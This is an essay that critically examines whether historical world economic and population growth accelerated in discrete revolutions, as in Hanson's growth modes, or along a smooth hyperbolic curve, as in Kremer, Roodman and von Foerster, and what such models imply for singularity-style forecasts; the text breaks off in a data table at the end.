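# Technological growth as a series of revolutions: does the Industrial Revolution predict accelerating progress for civilisations in general?

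## What is claimed when growth is called a series of revolutions?

The world economy has grown for as far back as anyone can estimate its size, and over the long run its growth has become much faster. Historians commonly divide this record into three eras: foraging for most of the human past, farming for most of the last several thousand years, and industry for roughly the last two centuries. Some writers see a repeating pattern in which each move to a new era is a technological revolution that raises the rate of growth. They use this pattern to forecast even faster growth on Earth, and sometimes to guess at the history of civilisations elsewhere.

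In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, about every 909 years under farming, and about every 15 years by the end of the twentieth century. These are annual growth rates of roughly 0.0003%, 0.08% and just under 5%. Growth has been a little slower since then. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) found that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of 3.7% a year.

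### The vocabulary of growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year. It was $74 trillion in 2019, according to Roodman's plain-language essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its current growth rate. This is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years.

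Nobody measured GWP in antiquity, and historians infer the early figures mostly from population. This works because most past economies were Malthusian, meaning that better technology ended up supporting more people and left average income near its old level. If a new crop doubles a village's harvest, then some generations later the village has twice as many people, eating about as well as their ancestors did. Population therefore tracks output, and the economic historian Brad DeLong used this link to build a GWP series reaching back to one million BCE. However, any error in the population figures also becomes an error in GWP, and there are very few figures for the deep past. Hanson discarded DeLong's numbers from before 10,000 BCE, which rested on one source's forty-year-old speculations, and replaced them with two newer estimates, on which the doubling time for foragers depends.

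Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that changes in labour, land and capital cannot account for, a rough measure of technology and organisation. If the same workers, fields and tools yield 10% more wheat after a change in crop rotation, TFP has risen by 10%. The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone uses "efflorescence" for a period in which population, income and technique all rise for generations and then level off or fall, as in Song China. Growth is sustained when income per person rises for centuries without a reversal.

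Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so doubling times shrink and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In the step model, history is a sequence of growth modes, Hanson's term for long periods of roughly constant growth, with comparatively short transitions between them. The table shows an imaginary quantity growing from 1 to 6 over five periods under each model.

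| Shape (growth in each period) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (43% throughout) | 1.00 | 1.43 | 2.05 | 2.93 | 4.19 | 6.00 |
| Hyperbolic (20%, 25%, 33%, 50%, 100%) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Stepwise (20% three times, then 86% twice) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.44 | 1.73 | 3.22 | 6.00 |

The hyperbolic and stepwise rows are close throughout, and measurement errors of about 15% would be enough to hide the difference. But their forecasts are very different. One period later, the exponential quantity is 8.6 and the stepwise quantity is 11.2, while the hyperbolic formula, 6/(6 − t) after t periods, divides by zero. No real economy can follow the formula that far, so a hyperbolic trend has to break before then.

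### Three claims

Someone who calls growth a series of revolutions may be making as many as three separate claims: that human growth has accelerated, that it accelerated in steps, and that civilisations in general would do the same. A person can accept that growth accelerated without accepting that it did so in steps, or accept both for humans and doubt that they hold for other civilisations.

A run of doublings that each took less time than the one before would be evidence of acceleration. The post *Hyperbolic growth* uses DeLong's estimates to show such a run. Starting from year 0, world output first doubled in about 1,000 years, then in about 600, 200, 100 and 40. Evidence that ancient populations grew much faster than historians suppose would count against the claim, and so would long stretches in which doubling times lengthened. Doubling times have lengthened recently. The doubling that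 ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking longer still. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, a survey of the same estimates, growth over the last half-century lags far behind the long-run trend. So there is good evidence that growth accelerated until the middle of the twentieth century, but not that it has kept accelerating since.

The claim about steps also requires growth rates to have stayed at a few distinct levels for long periods and moved between them quickly. Centuries spent at intermediate rates would count against it, as would a rate that climbed steadily with the size of the economy. Whether growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve matters for forecasts. As Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes, a history made of growth modes raises the question of whether another, faster mode could follow. If growth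 followed a smooth curve, the question is why it has recently fallen below that curve.

Curve-fitting alone will not settle the matter. A participant in the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity* pointed out that a curve plus an unspecified error term fits any data. One could declare the Manhattan skyline to be the true path of world population and attribute every mismatch to error. A meaningful test has to state in advance how large the errors are likely to be and how they behave.

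The best evidence about civilisations in general would come from a second technological species, but nobody has one to study. The next best would come from human societies that developed with little contact. If several of them had gone through the same transitions independently, that would support the general claim. Societies that reached a high level of technique and then stalled would weaken it, particularly if no outside shock explains the stall. The global growth record helps little because it is a single series with two large transitions. Industry also spread largely by imitation, so the countries that industrialised later are not independent cases.

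### From Henry Adams to Kurzweil

The idea of accelerating progress is older than the data on it. The American historian Henry Adams tried to measure progress in *A Law of Acceleration (1904)*, a chapter of his autobiography. He estimated that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and checked this rate against the power of ocean steamers. A ship of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought was close enough. He had no series for the eighteenth century but proposed a doubling period of twenty-five or fifty years. He said the exact period mattered little once the reader accepted the acceleration, but this assumes what he needed to show.

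Adams went further in a 1909 essay, later printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided the history of thought into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gives a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years follows, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought reaches the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, pick out the later date and present Adams as a forerunner of present-day forecasts about AI. But 2025 was his alternative date, and the results depend on the unit of time. In months, the mechanical phase is 3,600 long, and the square root of that is 60,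 so the electric phase lasts five years instead of about seventeen.

The French writer François Meyer proposed a "law of evolutionary acceleration" in 1947. As Roodman recounts, Meyer's evidence from human history consisted of four upswings, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them shrink from 3,950 years to about 1,650 and then to 650. Three gaps are a small sample, and Meyer chose the dates himself.

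The ecologist Edward Deevey supplied numbers in 1960, when he published a chart of human population over a million years. He used logarithmic scales for population and for time before the present, and the line rose in three waves, for toolmaking, farming and industry. The waves are partly a product of the scales. A logarithmic time axis squeezes the distant past and stretches the recent past, so steady exponential growth looks like a rise followed by a plateau. Hanson noted that several later authors took the plateaus for periods of real stability. But Deevey's line was close to straight overall, and on those scales a straight line means hyperbolic growth that reaches infinity somewhere around the present. The chart therefore already supported both readings of history, as a series of steps and as smooth acceleration. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published an equation for the smooth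 version in the same year.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion separately. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann had said that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983 and expanded the argument in a 1993 paper. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the 1993 paper: the general acceleration of technology, competition to build superhuman machines first, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. With Vinge's version, the argument no longer had to rest on a historical growth curve, because a machine that improves its successors would speed up progress regardless of how growth had changed in the Neolithic.

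In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) joined the two lines of thought. His law holds that evolution, biological or technological, uses the methods it has already produced to create better ones, so its pace keeps rising. Each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then takes over, so progress across the successive S-curves keeps accelerating. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and then integrated circuits. By his figures, computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

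Kurzweil's model relates W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, to V, the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(at)·W, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. The solution he prints has t² in the exponent, which is slower than his assumptions imply, although the curve he fits to the twentieth-century data is a true double exponential. Unlike a hyperbola, a double exponential stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil says that his singularity involves no mathematical infinity. The result depends heavily on the assumption that V is proportional to W. If each further gain in computing power took more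 knowledge than the last, growth would be slower.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accepts the cascade of S-curves but denies that it can go on forever. He argues that small S-curves fit inside a larger one that also levels off. In the standard S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional both to what the process has already achieved and to what remains before its ceiling. Such a curve looks exponential for a long time, and by Modis's calculation it departs from the matching exponential by 15% only when it has reached 13% of its ceiling. Kurzweil therefore cannot rule out a ceiling by pointing to past growth, though Modis also faces the problem that early data are of little help in locating it.

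### The objection to milestone charts

To extend the law to the time before computers, Kurzweil plotted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One axis shows how long before the present each event occurred, and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

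The obvious problem is that whoever lists the milestones also chooses them, and recent ones come more easily to mind. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a precise version of this bias. People and their history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they go further back, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets as much space as the one from four to eight. Important events would then seem to crowd towards the present no matter when someone drew up the list.

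Suppose a chronicler with this habit keeps one event for each halving of the distance to the present, such as events 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years ago. The gap after each event is half of that event's distance from the present, so the rate of milestones per year is 2 divided by the distance. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed the milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts and found that their rate is almost exactly 2.054 divided by the number of years remaining until 2029. Korotayev takes the closeness of the fit as evidence of a real law, and rightly corrects Kurzweil for calling a hyperbolic curve exponential. But the chronicler's habit would produce nearly the same curve even if history had not accelerated, so a good fit is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

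Kurzweil answered the charge that he chose events selectively by combining fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and showing that they share the trend. Modis, who had compiled the lists, acknowledges that only twelve were independent. He dated the events in one list himself and based another on his own guesses, and the other lists heavily influenced both. Korotayev has a better reply. Alexander Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva drew up their lists at almost the same time, from different sources and without knowing of each other, and both lists show acceleration. This rules out one man's taste as the source of the pattern, but not a bias that everyone living around the year 2000 would share.

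Modis himself raised the worry about memory in 2012, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that if the list includes only the few most important milestones of 700,000 years, they should stay important as time passes, and that people recognised the latest ones, such as the internet and AI, at once. This helps somewhat, since people are unlikely to have forgotten a milestone as important as farming. But the list still depends on people today judging which events rank highest, and the objection is that this judgement may be unreliable.

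The milestones have produced poor forecasts. Modis's extension of the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one every six days by 2022. The S-curve he preferred put the next milestone in 2033, which was too late if AI counts as one, as he now says. When critics extended the line on Kurzweil's chart into the future, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this invalid and said that the graphs show only that there has been acceleration in the past. Population and GWP are better evidence even of past acceleration, because nobody has to decide which events were important before counting people or adding up output.

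## How does the step model turn past revolutions into a forecast?

Robin Hanson's step model uses estimates of world output instead of a list of milestones. He fits several growth modes to the record, measures how much faster each was than the one before, and assumes that the next will bring a similar speed-up. As he revised the work between 1998 and 2000, his forecast for the next mode's doubling time fell from months or years to weeks, and then to days.

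### Fitting the modes

In the May 2000 version of his paper, Hanson uses 54 estimates of world product, the earliest for two million BCE. The unit is one person's subsistence income, so ten thousand foragers living at subsistence have a world product of ten thousand. His first model treats world product as the sum of several modes, each growing exponentially. The faster modes start too small to make a visible difference for a very long time, then overtake the slower ones. Hanson chose the sizes and growth rates that minimise the squared errors in the logarithm of world product, so a 10% error counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1950.

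Four modes fitted the series with an average error of 1.8%, and three fitted visibly worse. The foraging mode doubled every 230,000 years, the farming mode every 860 years, and the industrial mode every 15 years. The industrial mode became the largest term in 1903. The fourth mode, between farming and industry, doubled every 58 years, and Hanson found it hard to interpret. It seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for a plain sum of modes to fit.

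He therefore tried a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

world product = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the sum of the two modes. When a is very large, the result is the larger of the two modes, so the new one takes over at once. The growth rate of the combination is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). When a is small and positive, the change is slow because y has to become many times larger than x before its weight gets close to one.

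The table gives the CES results from May 2000, with speed-ups calculated from the doubling times. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings it produced | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 times | 8.9 | – |
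| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 245 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 145 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The average error was 1.7%, hardly better than the four-mode sum's, and both models have eight adjustable numbers. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004, though it has at most three adjustable numbers. A plausible reading of the values of a is that farming and foraging competed for land and labour, so farming replaced foraging quite sharply, while farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better technology.

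Hanson's forecast starts from the 6.3-year doubling time for industry, but the world economy has never doubled that fast. In the CES model, growth approaches this rate slowly. With a = 0.094, industry's weight takes about 430 years to climb from 10% to 90%, and it reaches half only in 2020. The fitted curve therefore has world output growing by about 5% a year in 2000, by 5.7% in 2020 and eventually by almost 12%. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, so the acceleration in the curve did not happen.

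### From the fit to the forecast

Hanson gets the next doubling time by dividing 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups. The largest, 245, gives 1.3 weeks, and the smallest, 145, gives 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. In his illustration, the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

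Hanson had earlier expected much slower growth. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message to a mailing list, he put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 abstract gives it in weeks. The December 2000 abstract gives "days, not years", although Hanson says there that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this. These two estimates are closer than they sound, since 1.3 weeks is about nine days. The later text that Cold Takes quotes gives "roughly two weeks or less".

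The choice of formula makes a much larger difference. With the four-mode sum, the same method gives next doubling times of 0.05 (under three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The sum and the CES model fit the past almost equally well, so the historical record gives little reason to prefer the CES model's narrower forecast. Most of that forecast's apparent precision comes from Hanson's preference for the CES model.

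To estimate when the next mode will arrive, he assumes that each mode multiplies world product by a similar factor. For industry, he measures this factor by comparing actual output with what farming and foraging alone would have produced. By 2000 industry had already produced more than 9.2 doublings, compared with 8.9 for foraging and 7.6 for farming. If industry had lasted for only as many doublings as farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976, and if it had matched foraging, in 1996. Both dates had passed when he wrote, with no sign of a new mode. If industry instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

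Hanson also tried counting only the doublings that occur while a mode is dominant. For industry this count starts in 2020, so seven or eight doublings of 6.3 years each lead to about 2067. Foraging's total gives 2075, and brain growth's gives 2120. The four-mode sum adds 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. That makes ten dates spread over two centuries, three of them already past in 2000. Most of the rest fall "within the next century", as Hanson put it, but this is weak evidence that modes end on a schedule.

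### How much can three transitions support?

The forecast assumes that every speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution. If so, the chance that a new draw falls between the lowest and highest of three earlier ones is exactly one half, whatever the distribution looks like. So even if every number in the table is right, the next doubling time has only an even chance of lying between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Without brain growth, there are only two earlier draws, and the chance falls to one third.

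There is good reason to leave out brain growth, which Hanson himself says is not directly comparable with growth in world product. According to his source, the largest animals doubled in mass every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled every 50 million. Together these imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years. Leaving out brain growth barely changes the forecast growth rate, but it removes the latest date from each of his sets of dates.

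The timing is even less certain. *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the number of doublings in a phase as a draw from an exponential distribution with an unknown average. It estimates that average from foraging's 8.9 doublings and farming's 7.5, and allows for the at least ten that industry has already had. On these assumptions, the median is about 11 more doublings, or 220 years if each takes 20 years. There is a one-in-ten chance that the phase ends within 30 years and a one-in-ten chance that it lasts more than 1,100. A Pareto distribution, which allows for extremely long phases, raises the median to about 175 doublings. Two past phases are too few to show which distribution is right, but the author prefers the exponential, partly because a very long run of doublings may be physically impossible.

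The start of foraging is also very hard to date. *Phase transitions and AGI* notes that it may have been around 200,000 BCE instead of two million. If output still doubled 8.9 times before farming, each doubling took about 22,000 years. Growth during foraging was then about 1,550 times faster than brain growth, and growth during farming was only 24 times faster than during foraging. Dividing 6.3 years by these speed-ups gives a next doubling time of about a day and a half or three months, respectively. The three speed-ups in the table are similar only if foraging began very early.

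Hanson tested his models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the twentieth century. The four-mode sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the start of industry's dominance in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. He concluded that the models estimate growth rates better than timing. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows how well the models extend an existing mode, while the forecast is about one that nobody has seen.

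A closer test would be to predict industry from the modes before it. Someone in 1700 who knew the earlier figures in the table could have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by the two earlier speedups, 150 and 245, to predict a next doubling time of 3.7 to 6.1 years. That is near the CES model's 6.3 years, but the fastest actual doubling of the world economy took about 15. The predicted date would have been far too late. Farming would have lasted until about 3200 CE if it had gone through as many doublings as foraging, and until about 9700 CE if it had gone through as many as brain growth.

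A reader of the LessWrong essay objected that the word "phase" makes three loosely related changes look like products of one mechanism. The author agreed that the evidence is thin, but replied that any forecast needs some model, and that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either. This is a fair reason to take another transition seriously, but it does not make the two-week figure more reliable.

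### Which revolutions count?

Listing revolutions involves the same kind of choice as listing milestones. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, count three industrial revolutions where Hanson has a single mode. The first, the age of steam, raised productivity growth in England from about 2% to 5% a decade, according to an estimate they take from other economists. For the other two they use growth in world output per person, which rose from 0.54% to 1.20% a year with the second revolution, between about 1870 and 1914, and from 1.20% to 2.50% with the digital revolution after 1970. Each revolution made growth 2 to 2.5 times faster, whereas Hanson's modes make it more than a hundred times faster.

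Ye and colleagues use these factors to build a scenario in which AI acts as another industrial revolution. Output per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, compared with 1.8% in their baseline. At 4.1%, average income doubles about every 17 years. In Hanson's forecast, which also extends a pattern of past revolutions, the whole economy doubles every two weeks.

Some of the gap comes from what they measure. Hanson's figures are for total output, and in a Malthusian economy the change from foraging to farming would barely show in output per person. The third of the smaller steps is also doubtful, because growth in total world output slowed after 1975, which makes it hard to credit digital technology with speeding it up.

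The forecast also depends on how many steps we count. A 145-fold speed-up can be counted as one step, two 12-fold steps or five steps of about 2.7-fold each. If the next step is like the previous ones, the 6.3-year doubling time falls to about two weeks in the first case, six months in the second and more than two years in the third. Hanson's own four-mode sum has the same problem. Its puzzling 58-year mode splits the rise from farming to industry into a 15-fold step and a 4-fold step, and his four-year forecast comes from the smaller one.

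Hanson has argued against adding a revolution to prehistory. Many archaeologists once believed that modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that his model doesn't allow for a change of that size at that time. He cites newer findings of more gradual development, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought. These findings count against an extra step, but they fit smooth acceleration just as well, and he admits that data on the forager and early farming eras are poor. In the same post he restates the forecast as a doubling every month or faster, within a century or so.

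### Why a faster mode might need a larger economy

A fitted curve does not explain why growth should change speed. Roodman points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors, at levels too small to measure. This has strange results in the four-mode sum. Its industrial term doubles every 15 years and was worth roughly two billion subsistence incomes in 1903, so in about 1440 it would have been worth less than one person's subsistence.

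Hanson suggests a more sensible mechanism, in which a new mode cannot start until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In another version, a larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode, so it is likely to find one sooner. The mode then begins as a small, fast-growing sector inside the old economy. This would explain why a few thousand foragers did not grow at industrial speed, but not why each mode should be over a hundred times faster than the last or why the thresholds should be evenly spaced. According to Cold Takes, there are no very strong reasons to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern, although Hanson's extrapolation is still a reasonable best guess if they do.

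Hanson's forecast depends on a faster mode being possible, and he allows that the economy may already be approaching its fundamental limits. He calls the results "fantastic", but adds that a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand. Roodman observes that an endless series of such revolutions would end in a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. If one mode doubled the economy every two weeks, eight doublings would take 16 weeks. If each later mode were 150 times faster than the last, the next eight doublings would take about 18 hours, and all the later modes together would add only a few minutes. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the process well before a singularity. Even a slow new mode, doubling every two years for twenty doublings, would last only forty years, and he thinks growth would very likely reach those limits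 within a few decades after that at most.

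## Do the long-run data show steps or one smooth acceleration?

The main alternative to Hanson's growth modes is a single hyperbolic equation that describes the whole record. On this view, the famous revolutions are only periods when growth sped up more than usual.

### A growth rate that rises with size

The equation is:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is GWP, or population in the older studies, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. When B is 0, size has no effect and growth is exponential. When B is 1, an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, and Roodman uses a change of variable to show why y then becomes infinite at a finite date.

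The growth rate is dy/dt divided by y, so an equivalent form is dy/dt = s·y^(1+B). Now let x = y^(−B), a number that shrinks towards zero as y grows. By the chain rule:

dx/dt = −B · y^(−B−1) · dy/dt = −B · s

The terms in y cancel, so x falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero, at which point y is infinite. The time this takes is the current x divided by B·s, which equals 1/(B × the current growth rate). For example, if B is 0.5 and growth is 4% a year, y becomes infinite in 50 years.

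Adding up doublings gives the same result without calculus. Roodman's estimate of B for GWP is 0.55, which means that each doubling raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years, then 9, then 6, then 4. The infinite series adds up to about 41 years, ending in 2060. The table repeats the sum for other values of B.

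| B | Next doubling, after one of 19 years | Total time until infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 years | never |
| 0.1 | 17.7 years | 265 years |
| 0.55 | 13.0 years | 41 years |
| 1 | 9.5 years | 19 years |

A small B delays infinity but does not prevent it. The calculation also has a poor record. If it starts from the 15-year doubling that ended in 1975, with B at 0.55, it gives about 10 years for the next doubling and a date of 2007 for infinity. The next doubling actually took 20 years.

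### From von Foerster to Kremer

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. They got a B of almost exactly 1 and a date of infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. They announced the date as Friday 13 November 2026, the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth. They expected food technology to keep up with population growth, and wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" instead of starving.

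The date has now passed. Researchers marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*. The forecast held up for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the curve only in about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The gap then widened fast, and for 2020 the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the real number.

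The growth rate had started falling much earlier. In UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says it peaked in the early 1960s, just after the paper appeared. So the total stayed on or above the curve for about thirty years after the mechanism behind the curve had stopped working. Anyone who judges a hyperbolic trend by how closely the totals follow it may notice the break decades late.

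The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, says that von Foerster's mistake was to treat a passing demographic pattern as a timeless law. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replies that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that he expected society to bring population under control. Rocha is probably right about the intention, since the paper called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. But Birchenall's warning still applies to anyone who uses the equation as a serious forecast.

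The economist Michael Kremer tested the equation more carefully in 1993. He assembled population estimates going back a million years and used a regression to see whether the growth rate between each pair of dates depended on the population at the start. Roodman cites estimates of B from this work of 1.03 and 1.22, so the growth rate rose at least in proportion to population.

Roodman objects that Kremer's regression handles chance inconsistently. If growth is hyperbolic, a lucky decade makes the population larger, and a larger population then grows faster, so good and bad luck compound. Kremer's regression instead adds a separate error to each interval, and uses the same kind of error whether the interval is ten years or a thousand. The inconsistency matters most for the ancient figures, which are centuries or millennia apart.

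### Roodman's model with chance built in

Roodman's model has three parts: growth that rises with the size of the economy, a small steady loss of productive capacity, and continuous random shocks that affect later growth. Running it repeatedly from the same starting point produces different histories, such as one in which the wheel comes a thousand years early and another in which it never comes.

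His preferred fit uses GWP from 10,000 BCE, with one observation per decade after 1950. It gives B = 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. Exponential growth would mean B = 0, which is eleven standard errors below that estimate. In the model, the median date at which GWP reaches infinity is 2047. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69, which is better evidence of the model's rigidity than of what will happen.

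The 2047 date is thirteen years earlier than the date obtained by adding up doublings, because the fitted curve runs ahead of the actual economy. For the curve to reach infinity in 2047 without random shocks, the economy would have had to grow by about 6.5% in 2019, far above the actual rate.

Other choices of data change these results less than one might expect. B ranges from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether the data include the years before 10,000 BCE and whether the figures after 1950 are annual or ten-yearly. Roodman also tried multiplying the old figures by a factor that reaches 2.7 for the earliest dates, and separately dividing them by it. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is good evidence that some acceleration is real. But each adjustment moves all the old figures in the same direction, so neither tests the effect of estimates that are too high for some centuries and too low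 for others. Such errors could create a step in the data or hide one.

The model does worse on the timing of the acceleration. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and found about a one in ten chance of output as high as 1820's. That alone would be unremarkable, but output in 1870 and 1913 was also high relative to the model's predictions, and since 1960 each observation has been lower in its predicted range than the one before. If the model were right, high and low results would come in no particular order.

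The step model roughly predicts a run of high results followed by a run of low ones. If the world economy jumped to a faster growth rate in the nineteenth century and then stayed near it, a smooth curve would first be too low and later too high. Roodman accepts that the shocks in his model do not fully explain the pattern. Another possible explanation is that good and bad periods last longer than his model allows. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, points out that one stagnant doubling makes another more likely, whereas Roodman's shocks are independent.

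The equation also works less well for the deeper past. When Roodman fits it to a million years of data, it implies a 98% chance of never taking off from that starting point. When he fits it to data from 10,000 BCE onward, takeoff is almost certain. He prefers the shorter series partly because the development of language, perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, may have changed how technology accumulates. That is sensible, but it means the smooth account must include at least one break.

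The equation also does not work well for income per person, which barely moved for millennia and then rose sharply. When the equation is fitted to that series, the median simulated history reaches infinite income by 6600 BCE. A single equation cannot easily produce both a long Malthusian plateau and a sudden rise, so the case for smooth acceleration applies only to total output and population.

### How Roodman reads an impossible forecast

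Roodman does not expect infinite output. When a model produces an infinity, he argues, it has gone beyond the range where it applies, and something it leaves out has begun to matter. He suggests three such omissions. The equation assumes that every gain spreads instantly through the economy, a simplification that is harmless when growth is 1% a year but serious when it is 1% an hour. It also assumes that people keep dividing output between consumption and investment by fixed rules, however fast the world is changing. And it ignores the limited supply of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

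He studied the last of these by simulating an economy in which production uses up natural resources that otherwise renew themselves slowly. Output took off as before, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. The simulation shows that a small change to the equations can make accelerating growth end in a crash instead of an infinity. It isn't a forecast of collapse, because he chose the numbers to illustrate the point.

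He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Standard growth theory is not strong evidence against this, because it produces steady growth by assuming that some input, usually technology or population, grows at a constant rate. When every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs in his equations. Growth may speed up greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or the system may break down.

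This lesson is reasonable, but much weaker than the forecast that led to it. "Less stable than it looks" is compatible with a boom, a collapse or a long slowdown, and does not depend on the date of 2047. Roodman treats the model as an outside view, a forecast from broad historical patterns, to compare with more detailed knowledge of today's economy.

### What the numbers rest on

Both the smooth curve and the steps depend on data series that a few people compiled from very little evidence. For population before modern times, Kremer and Roodman both rely mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Rival estimates seldom differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because their compilers copied and adjusted each other's figures, adding evidence from ancient censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed.

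Estimating GWP also requires a figure for income per person. Roodman uses the economist Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 and for later dates. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year. Between these points, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. This assumption fails for the Black Death, after which historians think European incomes rose because there were fewer people. In Roodman's series, world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

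DeLong filled the same gaps by measuring how income and population growth moved together between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, then applying that relationship to the distant past. This method gives rising incomes between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison estimated a slight fall. DeLong also multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for better and more varied goods. This adjustment alone accounts for two of the rapid modern doublings in his series. Roodman leaves out this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800, and nobody knows by how much.

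The HYDE database includes rough margins of error for historical population figures. Roodman uses these margins to give uncertain observations less weight in his fit.

| Year | Margin of error | Weight in Roodman's fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 0.33 |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 0.47 |
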